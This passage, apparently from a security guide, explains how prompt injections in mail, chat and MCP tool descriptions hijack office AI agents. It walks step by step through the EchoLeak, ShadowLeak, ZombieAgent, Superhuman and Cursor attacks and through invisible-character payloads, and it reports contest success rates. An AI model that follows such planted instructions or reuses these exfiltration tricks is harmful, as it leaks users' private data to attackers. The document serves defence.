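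This design protects readers best of the three, and it would have kept the consultant from learning about the fee. It also makes an agent less useful, since a single guest can block it from using most of its information. The memory rule can even withhold facts that the consultant is allowed to read elsewhere, only because the consultant was absent when the agent recorded them. Kolhe's version needs accurate, current permissions from every connected system, and a mistake in any of them leads to a wrong answer. Kolhe, who is building an agent security business at the identity company Okta, says software can compute the overlap in milliseconds but gives no measurements.

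Checking who can read a message also doesn't prevent every leak. Kolhe lists Rehberger's link-preview leak as an example of what happens without this check, but every member of that private channel could have been entitled to read the message. To prevent it, the check would have to count the linked website as a reader too, or the company would have to turn off previews. Read permissions also don't stop a guest from writing an instruction that the model follows.

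People who join later are a problem for all three designs. If new members can read a channel's history, the consultant who joins on Monday can see a post that was suitable for the twelve employees there on Friday. A check at the time of posting can't prevent this. The company could require approval before anyone adds an outsider to a channel where the assistant has posted, or start a new channel for work with the consultant.

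## Mailboxes that outsiders can write to

Anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to the mailbox that the office assistant reads, whereas a consultant has to join a channel before posting in it. The mailbox also holds private correspondence, and the assistant can send mail through the same connection.

Mail can also take effect after a delay, because the assistant searches the mailbox when the employee asks for something, not when a message arrives. A message becomes part of the model's input only if the search returns it.

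### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose the company's chat service shows link previews. A stranger sends the employee a mail titled "Guide to travel expenses". It contains an instruction to look up the finance department's latest figures, put them in a link and post the link in the project channel.

| Day | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The stranger's mail arrives | The assistant does not read it |
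| Tuesday | A reviewer checks the settings and tool definitions | Both match the approved versions |
| Wednesday | The employee asks about the supplier's contract | The search returns other mail |
| Thursday | The employee asks how to claim a train fare | The search returns the stranger's mail, and the assistant posts the link |

The chat service then opens the link to generate a preview, which sends the figures to the stranger's web server. The employee had asked about a train fare and saw no approval prompt, because the prompt covers only mail to outsiders. An investigator who read only Thursday's new mail would not find the cause, so the log has to record which messages each search returned.

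Deleting the stranger's mail would end the problem for the office assistant, which keeps no memory between sessions. An agent with memory could store the instruction and follow it for weeks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which presents a set of agent tests, includes such an attack. The injected text is an instruction to save a lasting rule to mail out the user's cloud files and then delete the sent message.

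### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs built an attack on it that needed one mail and no click from the victim. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it got past each protection:

1. Microsoft had a classifier that was supposed to keep prompt injections away from the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the mail through.
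2. Copilot had to retrieve the mail. The researchers repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that the mail would match many questions.
3. The mail asked for the most sensitive information in the model's input, as part of a web address.
4. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it didn't recognise an alternative way of writing them.
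5. The same alternative notation worked for images, which a browser loads without a click.
6. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved addresses. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the secret on to the attacker's server.

The mail also contained an instruction never to mention it, for "compliance" reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the message that had caused the leak.

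The second step works because many search systems turn each passage into a list of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system splits a long mail into passages, so it can match a wider range of questions than a short one. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but the headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the mail for various topics.

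Anything in the model's input could have leaked, including earlier conversation and any files, mail or chats that Copilot had fetched to answer the question. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and SC Media reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw.

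Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, and that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content. The gaps in the link filter and the approved list were ordinary programming problems with standard fixes, but the classifier's failure is harder to fix because the mail looked like something a colleague might write. Kolhe counts EchoLeak among the leaks in which a system checked who could read the data but not who would receive the answer.

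The office assistant's host shows replies as plain text, so it would not load an image in a reply. In Thursday's attack, a different program fetches the link to preview it, which has the same effect as loading an image.

### Leaks from the provider's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources for a report, and users can connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on this setup. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL containing them. The attack starts when the user asks for research on the day's email.

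Radware's early attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious or would not open the suspicious address. Later versions of the mail claimed that the agent had full authorisation and told it to retry. The agent then opened the address but sometimes left out the personal data. The final version asked the agent to encode the data first, giving security as the reason. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran.

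In EchoLeak, the leak began with a request from the victim's browser, on a machine that the company could monitor. In ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the company's network controls couldn't detect the request. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open, whereas chat programs often limit which addresses they load images from. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

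OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how an attacker could get around this. The attacker's email supplies a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and the agent spells out the stolen data by opening them in order, without altering any of them. As in the first attack, the email takes effect when the user next asks for something involving Gmail.

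Radware also made the attack persistent, using a shared file rather than the mail itself to plant the lasting instruction. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service, but ChatGPT could still use a connected service after using its memory. The file added a rule to memory that, whenever the user wrote anything, ChatGPT should read a mail with a certain subject line and follow its instructions. An attacker could presumably change those instructions later by sending a new mail with that subject.

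OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December 2025. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the company restricted which links in emails the agent may open.

### Cases from 2026

The mail program Superhuman had a flaw much like EchoLeak. PromptArmor showed that one untrusted email could make Superhuman's AI assistant put the contents of other messages into an image address. The browser allowed images from docs.google.com, where the attacker had a Google Form. Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that such a form stores data sent to it in a web address. The leaked messages included financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman issued a fix. In both cases, a list of approved addresses failed because a service at one of them would accept or forward data for anyone.

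Some programs act on mail as soon as it arrives. One of them, AgenticMail, gives agents their own mail addresses and phone numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57495* (2026) records that any outside mail that reached one inbox made AgenticMail resume its operator's session in the coding tool Claude Code. Debian's *CVE-2026-57495* adds that the session ran with permission checks bypassed and with the attacker's text in the prompt. The code that resumed the session didn't check that the mail came from the operator, although another part of the program did. Later versions fix this. CodeAnt AI's *Indirect Prompt Injection (CWE-94) via Email Channel in Nanobot Personal AI Assistant* (2026) lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for a flaw in Nanobot's mail channel that attackers could exploit without logging in.

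Criminals have started to put prompt injections in mail, mostly aimed at AI security tools rather than mail assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real mail tried to make these tools rate a message as harmless. By October, Sublime had also seen one meant for mail assistants. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes it as invoice fraud with invisible instructions, sent mainly to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000.

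Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, relays a similar example from the security company Barracuda. If the recipient overlooked the email, its hidden text could make an assistant present it as urgent in a summary. Such an attack works even on an assistant that can't send anything, because the recipient carries out the harmful step. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

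### A contest to attack a mail assistant

The largest public test of attacks on a mail assistant ran between December 2024 and April 2025. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to write mail that would make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt, but could not see the assistant's output.

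In the hardest scenario, a simulated user asked about the second quarter's budget, and a search returned the ten most relevant messages. The attacker's mail had to be among them, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a profit forecast from another message to an outside address. The results for GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest, were as follows:

| Defence | How it works | Teams that eventually succeeded |
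|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A trained program looks for injected instructions | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | The host marks the mail's text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | A program checks whether reading the mail shifted the model's internal activity away from its task | 44.0% |
| Model as judge | A language model looks for injections | 31.8% |
| All of these together | The mail has to get past every defence | 16.6% |

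These percentages are the share of teams attempting the scenario that eventually succeeded, not the success rate of single mails. In the contest's first phase, fewer than 1 per cent of all submissions succeeded. Successful teams needed an average of 89 earlier attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge, with very wide variation, so a low success rate per mail is a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

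Attackers also faced a trade-off, because wording that was better at steering the model was also easier to recognise. In the first phase, about 19 per cent of the mails that a detector caught made the assistant call the mail tool, compared with about 4 per cent of those that escaped detection.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences at once and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No submission beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. This phase used only the two simpler scenarios, in which the assistant summarised recent mail, so it doesn't show that the hardest scenario became safe.

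Both contest models are now old. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest mails on newer models and counted every unauthorised call to the mail tool as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 47 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 22.8 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The contestants had refined their attacks after failures, but nobody refined the new ones, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

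### Newer measurements

The contest's assistant and mailbox were simulated. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected the OpenClaw agent to a real Gmail test account and tested it with five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. They sent 50 mails per model, using ten kinds of injected text and five malicious goals. Between one and ten of the 50 attacks succeeded, depending on the model (2 to 20 per cent), so small differences between models mean little. Mail was safer than group chat in this setup, because instructions posted in group chats succeeded every time.

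As Ye and colleagues found with web pages, an attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker words the text. *LongPIBench* (2026) had models summarise mail that contained injected text. A plain instruction succeeded 1 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and never against GPT-4.1. When the text falsely claimed authority, the rates were 69 and 68 per cent. In *The Devil is in the Context*, GPT-4o mini without added defences resisted every attack in the original set but fell for 45 per cent of those in a newly generated set, though the two sets also differed in their tasks and goals.

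A newer or larger model isn't reliably safer. Across a range of agent tasks, *INFUSE* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 19.6 per cent. The rate was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) checked whether attackers in a later public contest had concentrated on certain models, and found that the more vulnerable models had not attracted more attackers.

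### What mail defences stop

A company can check mail at several points before it reaches the model:

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sender check | Forged addresses and commands from unauthorised senders | Text from a verified stranger, a hijacked account or a forwarded message |
| Injection filter | Crude or familiar wording | Instructions that read like ordinary business mail |
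| Removal of hidden text | Invisible characters, white or tiny text, comments in the mail's code | Instructions in plain sight |
| Limits on retrieval | Every instruction in the mail they exclude | Instructions in the mail they admit |

#### Sender checks

A mail server can verify that a message came from a system that the sender's domain has authorised. This check is essential for a program such as AgenticMail, which treats mail as a command from its operator. But the check doesn't show who wrote the text or whether it is safe. If a colleague forwards a supplier's message, the check correctly identifies the colleague, but the message still contains the supplier's instructions.

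Attackers can also send mail from systems with a good reputation. Barracuda's sample came from a public-sector domain, listed the same address as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score. Microsoft (2026) describes a fraud campaign that sent millions of messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. The service's valid authentication and good reputation made the messages look more like normal advertising.

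#### Filters and hidden text

When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on first-phase mails that had made the assistant call the mail tool, two versions of the text classifier caught 60 and 68 per cent of them, and the model acting as judge caught 99.4 per cent. The judge costs more to run, but it can check whether an instruction fits the user's request, which matters because real mail is full of instructions. One successful contest mail was a chatty note from a supposed friend who needed a confirmation sent right away because the boss was already yelling.

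Removing hidden text is easy and has few side effects. Microsoft recommends stripping a block of invisible characters that mirror ordinary letters. Mail routinely uses these characters only in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. In February 2026, the number of messages in which Microsoft found them rose from about 21,000 one day to more than 1.3 million the next. The messages it sampled contained no instructions for an AI. Fraudsters had inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words. Counts of hidden characters are therefore a poor measure of attacks on assistants.

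Removing hidden text from mail forces an attacker to write instructions that the employee could notice, but an employee who never opens the mail won't see them. Radware considers removal far less effective against attacks like ShadowLeak and recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's goal. Radware has a commercial interest here because it sells protection for agents, but EchoLeak supports its doubts about removal, since the wording of the mail used in that attack could pass for instructions to a person.

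#### Limits on retrieval and recipients

Excluding mail from a search is more reliable than judging its wording, because the model never reads the excluded text. The office assistant could search only mail from colleagues and from outsiders the employee has written to before, and read other messages only when the employee selects them. That would have kept the stranger's guide out of Thursday's search. It would not stop an instruction from the supplier, whose mail the employee needs, and it would sometimes hide a genuine message from a new customer.

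Returning fewer emails may also help. In the contest, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded least often when the assistant read only two emails. But the attacker's email was also in a different position in that scenario, so the number of emails may not be the reason.

A mail tool can restrict recipients as well. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), by Considus, which makes such a tool, describes removing some functions and refusing recipients according to where their address appeared. A recipient rule like this can block an address that appears only in a stranger's message, but it doesn't stop text from leaving through chat or the converter.

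Reddy and Gujral would go further and never put outside mail directly into the same model input as internal documents and the user's request. A strict version of this rule would prevent the office assistant from doing some ordinary work, such as comparing the supplier's latest mail with contract terms the company drafted internally.

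## Recording tool definitions and approving changes

A company can require a tool's definition to stay the same until someone has read the new one, but it can't freeze a mailbox or a chat channel, which exist to receive new messages. To pin a tool's definition, the host stores a fingerprint of the approved version and refuses or flags anything that differs. Microsoft (2026) warns that a change to a tool's metadata can redirect an agent as effectively as a change to its system prompt, so tool definitions deserve as much care as the company's own instructions.

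### Six steps for the converter

1. Fetch the complete tool list from the vendor's live server, using the assistant's own credentials.
2. Write each definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and fixed spacing between them.
3. Compute a hash of the server's address and the tool's name, description, schemas and annotations.
4. Store the hash together with the full text, the date and the approver's name.
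5. Repeat the first three steps at every later fetch, before the model reads anything.
6. If a hash differs or a tool is new, block the tool or ask the approver.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice two different texts never share one. If $H$ is the hash function, the fingerprint of a tool is

$$h = H(\text{address}, \text{name}, \text{description}, \text{schemas}, \text{annotations})$$

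The host offers the tool to the model only while the current $h$ equals the stored one. The host can tell from a different hash that something has changed but not what, so it also needs the old text.

The standard form prevents false alarms when a server sends the same definition with its fields in a different order. But the program should not change the text inside the fields. If it deleted invisible characters before computing the hash, someone could add a hidden instruction without changing the hash. Every comparison also has to follow the same rules. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that trimmed spaces from server descriptions before hashing them. A later check that didn't trim them reported 781 changed descriptions, and 34 of those reports were false.

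The first step should use the live server because a stored copy can be out of date. Of the same scanner's 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

Servers can also send the model general instructions that aren't tied to any tool. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 283 connectors, which link these assistants to outside services, began sending them between May and the end of June 2026. One connector's instructions were to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete, and PromptArmor points out that such feedback could contain sensitive data. The host should therefore store and compare these instructions too.

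### A definition before and after

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a test server that changed one of its tools between two fetches in the same session:

| Part | First fetch | Second fetch | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `list_dir` | `list_dir` | Yes |
| Description | Lists files in a directory. Returns names only. | The same text, plus an instruction to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials, pass them to another tool and hide this from the user | No |
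| Input schema | One required path | One required path | Yes |
| Hash of the whole definition | Stored at approval | Differs from the stored hash | No |

A host that compared only names and schemas would have accepted the second version.

### After a difference turns up

If the host blocks a new definition before the model reads it, the approver only has to read what changed and decide whether to allow it. In the converter's June definition, the approver would find two new optional inputs and a sentence recommending their use. The company might well decide that a better cover page isn't worth sending the vendor the text of its mail.

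There is more to do if some sessions have already run with the new text, for instance because the host compares definitions only once a day:

1. Suspend the tool, and cancel any calls to it that are waiting for approval.
2. Read the old and new definitions side by side, and ask the vendor about anything unexplained.
3. Find the sessions that included the new text, and check every tool call in them. A poisoned description can misuse other tools without the agent ever calling its own.
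4. Revoke any credentials that the server held or that the agent may have disclosed.
5. End the affected sessions, and delete any memory and stored tool lists they left behind.
6. Approve the new definition or remove the server.

Removing a server may leave its access tokens valid. According to Anthropic, when a user removes a remote server from its coding tool, Claude Code, the program deletes its own copy of the tokens but doesn't revoke them with the service that issued them. To revoke them, the user has to log out before removing the server, and this works only if the service supports revocation. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that resetting approvals doesn't revoke credentials, and that stopping a request doesn't undo commands or network requests that have already finished.

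Ending the sessions is necessary because the host passes the earlier conversation back to the model at every step. If a poisoned description led the model to write that all mail must go through a certain address, that sentence would stay in the conversation after the description was gone. Claude Code can also save a server's tool list and load it in a later session without first connecting to the server. Disabling the server deletes the saved list.

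### Approving a name in Cursor

Cursor once had a flaw that shows what happens when an approval covers only a name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found it in the way the program handled settings files in shared programming projects. Such a file can list MCP servers, with a name for each one and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and from then on trusted anything under the same name:

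1. An attacker who can edit the shared project adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. Cursor runs the new command on the colleague's machine without a prompt, and does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, used this to take remote control of a test machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10. Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. That version shows a new prompt after any change to an entry, even an added space.

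This fix covers changes to the settings file but not to the tool definitions a remote server sends. If the office assistant ran in Cursor, the vendor could rewrite every tool description without changing the converter's entry in that file, and the new approval prompt would never appear. A host therefore has to check both the settings and the definitions for changes.

Other coding tools still have gaps in how they check settings. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI may load changed project settings without asking again once the user has trusted the project. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* says Visual Studio Code generally asks again when a server's configuration changes, but not if the user starts the server directly from the settings file. The editor's security guide adds that servers listed in a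 trusted project's own settings can start without a separate prompt. In a coding editor from the data company Snowflake, a changed MCP configuration triggers a new prompt, but a changed skill or local plugin does not.

### Text that the approver can't see

Even a prompt that covers the whole definition fails if the approver sees less than the model receives. Rashidi examined this gap using invisible characters, which fraudsters have also inserted into mail. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns the letter "e" the number 65 in base 16 and its invisible counterpart E0065. An approval window typically shows nothing for the second character, but the host still passes it to the model.

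In Rashidi's example, the approver sees only the description "Formats code neatly," but the model also receives an instruction, in invisible characters, to send out secrets.

This was one of eight techniques in the study. The others included a plain instruction in a description, a dangerous default value and a tool with a trusted name. All eight got the attacker's text into what a host passes to the model. A simple filter for suspicious words missed four, and only the invisible text got past both the filter and the approver.

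Rashidi's test program simulated the approver's view by deleting invisible characters, on the assumption that common software doesn't display them. Rashidi didn't test the approval windows of actual products. The test also didn't use a language model, so the study shows that an approver can miss an instruction, but not that an agent would follow it. In the framework tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks with invisible characters never succeeded.

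The study also reports that the protocol didn't force a new approval for any of the eight techniques. Only one technique changed a definition after approval, so this result rests on a single case. It agrees with the specification, which doesn't require hosts to ask for approval again.

Rashidi recommends that hosts either show a visible marker for every character they can't display or refuse the definition. Pinning helps if someone adds the hidden text later, because the hash changes. An approver asked about two versions that look identical should treat this as a warning rather than a glitch. If the hidden text was already in the first version, the host will store it as approved.

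### Signed and versioned definitions

Pinning reveals that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which the provider of a tool gives each definition a version number and signs it with a secret key. The host then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails.
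2. It looks up the version that the user approved before. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the update.
5. If the version is older, it records a warning in its log, and a policy decides whether to allow the version, warn the user or block it.
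6. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions as approved.

The signature is most useful at the first approval, when the host has no earlier copy to compare against. An attacker can copy the name and description of the vendor's converter but can't sign them as the vendor. But the host needs a trustworthy source for the vendor's public key, such as a central registry.

A vendor that turns hostile can sign a hostile version too, so the user still has to notice what is wrong with it. Older versions are also a risk, because they can bring back flaws that the vendor has fixed. In Bhatt and colleagues' program outline, the host stores an older version as the approved one unless the company's policy blocks it, but blocking older versions by default is safer.

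The signed definition may include a hash of the server's interface contract, a document listing the requests that the service accepts. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this exposes changes to the service even when the tool's description stays the same, but it does so only if the change affects the contract. The converter's vendor could start keeping a copy of every file and still accept the same requests, so the hash would not change.

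Bhatt and colleagues have built a demonstration of the scheme on the MCP software kit for Python. A company can start pinning tool definitions on its own, but it can't introduce the scheme unless its vendors sign their definitions.

### How current hosts handle changed tools

ChatGPT comes close to pinning tool definitions. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that once an administrator approves a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. The vendor's later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator sees changes to existing actions as a marked-up comparison, and new actions are off by default.

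OpenAI also freezes the tool definitions of public plugins. A developer, jbrodriguez, asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small change to a tool description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that this was expected because a changed description requires a new version and another review.

The snapshot covers the tool definitions but not the code. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that tool calls still go to the developer's live server. The model may therefore read the converter's March definition while the June code handles its calls. OpenAI notes that calls can fail if the definition and the code no longer match, though compatible updates may keep working.

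When a server announces that its tools have changed, Visual Studio cancels the user's earlier approvals and fetches the new list. Microsoft's *Use MCP servers* says this is meant to prevent rug pulls. It is a sensible response to an honest server, but a hostile one can change its tools without announcing it.

Microsoft says Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, automatically adopts changes to a server's tools so that users always have the latest version. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* relays a Microsoft announcement that certain Microsoft 365 Copilot agents will also pick up new tool definitions while running, without being republished. Microsoft planned to complete this change by July 2026. Administrators can manage and audit the tools, but a new description may reach the model before any administrator has read it.

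Claude Code also fetches the new tool list when a server announces a change, and Anthropic's description of this step doesn't mention asking for approval again. For connectors in Claude, Anthropic says an administrator can set individual tools or whole categories to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone in the organisation. An administrator who sets a category to "Always allow" should check whether this covers tools the vendor adds later.

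Some Cursor users have the opposite problem. *Feature Request* reports that the program often keeps showing old tool definitions even after a reload, so it is hard to know which version is in use. An outdated list can delay a hostile change, but only by accident. The agent platform described in Boomi's *Managing MCP tools* holds back updates on purpose. It regularly checks servers for changes, marks a changed tool as "Stale" and leaves the update to the developer.

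A company whose host doesn't pin definitions can place a gateway between the host and the servers. The gateway can compare every tool list with the approved one and remove changed tools before the host receives them.

### How often the comparison will find something

Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots that covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days of a given date, 11.9 per cent of the records had changed in some way, and the description had changed in 3.3 per cent. The overall rate was fairly stable, at 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 per cent in three separate 30-day periods.

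For a company with 40 servers that behave like the registry average, this means about five changed records a month:

$$40 \times 0.119 \approx 4.8 \qquad 40 \times 0.033 \approx 1.3$$

The second result is the number of servers with a changed description.

It is easy to get a much higher estimate from the daily rate. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of the records changed. If every change affected a randomly chosen server, the share changed after 30 days would be

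$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

This is three times the measured figure because the same servers change repeatedly. About three quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, while the most active 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. Kraishan's much higher rates for the same registry cover only servers that had published more than one version, which excludes most of those that rarely or never change.

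Like Kraishan's census, the study measured registry records, not live tool lists, and descriptions in those records are limited to 100 characters. The figure of five a month therefore shows roughly how often publishers update their records, but it is a poor estimate of how many prompts pinning would cause.

PromptArmor found that 931 of the 2,517 connectors already available in Claude and ChatGPT (37 per cent) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Vendors added 1,686 tools to these connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it. Slack's connector grew from 14 tools to 32.

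At that rate, about 15 of 40 connectors would change in roughly six weeks. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers. Many of the updates were probably improvements that users wanted, and popular connectors may change more often than the average server. Still, these figures are closer to what an approver would face than the registry figures, because they count changes to tools.

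### Choosing what to reread

An auditor with little time might recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes in an initial period and selecting the top 5 per cent. This selection included about 20 per cent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. The share falls to about 10 per cent if servers that joined the registry later are included.

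Past changes help predict future ones. Servers whose description had changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8 per cent chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8 per cent for the rest. But in one of the tests, only 613 of 12,193 servers had any earlier description change. Selecting the top-ranked 5 per cent of servers included nearly all of these, and there was no information for ranking the others. New servers change more often than old ones, but they have no history to rank them by.

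Bharti recommends rereading a description whenever its hash changes, and rereading everything at fixed intervals. Rereading the whole registry every week would mean reading about 2,700 descriptions a day, while only about 39 change each day. A company with 40 servers has no reason to rank them. Its host can compare every definition at every fetch, and someone can reread all 40 servers' tools a few times a year. Rereading could catch something the first approver overlooked, which comparing hashes can't do.

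### Too many prompts

People who see frequent prompts learn to click without reading, so some products let users reduce the number of prompts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users have been able since June 2026 to choose whether connected apps always ask for permission, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes. These prompts concern actions, but they use up attention that users also need for prompts about changed definitions.

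One way to reduce the load is to have a single person approve each change for the whole company, as ChatGPT's workspace controls allow. In Visual Studio, by contrast, a corrected typo can cost every programmer their saved approvals. The host can also handle changes differently depending on what they affect:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The vendor removes a tool | Record it without asking |
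| The vendor adds a tool | Leave it switched off until someone needs it |
| A description or the explanation of an input has new wording | Have the approver read the difference before the next use |
| A tool has a new input | Check what data the agent would send through it |
| An annotation such as `readOnlyHint` changes | Check which approval prompts would disappear |
| The server moves to a new address | Suspend all its tools and confirm the move with the vendor |

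Poisoned descriptions usually change only the wording of a tool definition, so new wording should need approval even when the inputs stay the same, although this means many more prompts. A language model could summarise the differences for the approver, but that text may contain instructions aimed at a model, so the approver should always have the full text as well.

### Fixes that arrive late

Pinning also delays good updates. If the vendor corrects a description that has been leading agents to send too much data, the host will keep giving them the old, misleading text until someone approves the correction. According to a reply to plugin developers in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, even small updates require a new draft version, and each submission starts a new review cycle.

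Keeping the old definition protects a company less with a remote tool than with a local package. The company can keep running an old local package, but with a remote tool it keeps only the old text while the vendor runs new code. Blocking the tool until someone approves or rejects the change avoids this mismatch. For the office assistant, that might mean a day without PDF conversion, which is a minor inconvenience. A tool that the company depends on every hour needs an approver who can respond quickly.

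Administrators also need to find out when an app needs review. ChatGPT does not actively notify them, and its error messages don't prompt users to tell them. The company should therefore check for updates on a schedule or have its gateway send an alert.

### A first version that was already hostile

Pinning preserves whatever the company approved, including a poisoned description that nobody recognised. If a definition takes effect only when the user types "thank you", its hash is the same before and after the attack, so comparing hashes won't reveal it. The main protection is to read definitions carefully at the first approval, since automated scanners miss many such texts.

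Comparing a tool's current definition with the recorded one would catch some attacks that get past a first review. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack and the server that Fogel found both used changed definitions, which a host with pinning would have blocked as soon as it fetched them. But the host would have accepted the malicious version of postmark-mcp, because its definition had not changed.

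## Limiting and testing what new content can make an agent do

Pinning can't stop a stranger's mail, a guest's chat message or a change in the vendor's code, so the company has to assume that some hostile text will reach the model. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that a prompt injection or a mistake by the model can make an agent do anything that a user can make it do. The most dependable limits therefore work outside the model, in the host or in the company's other systems.

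### Simple limits, from weakest to strongest

A host can start by offering the model only the tools a task needs. The office assistant needs to search the mailbox to answer a question about train fares, but it doesn't need to post in chat, so the attack with the stranger's travel guide would have failed without the chat tool. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this limit on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. A model chose the tools for each task before the agent started work. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The limit doesn't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, for instance if the employee wants a summary of the week's mail posted in chat.

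Restricting where an agent can send data to a fixed list of destinations is a stronger limit because it applies regardless of what the model writes. The company could let the chat tool post only in channels without outsiders, and have its mail system reject outside recipients that nobody has approved. The list must exclude the vendor's support channel and any service that forwards data for strangers, since attackers used such forwarding services against Copilot and Superhuman. This limit adds no protection for the converter, which can already send data only to the vendor.

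A company can require a person's confirmation for actions whose destination it can't fix in advance, but people tire of being asked. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how often an agent asked for confirmation when it had to do so before every consequential call. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the agent completed only 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking.

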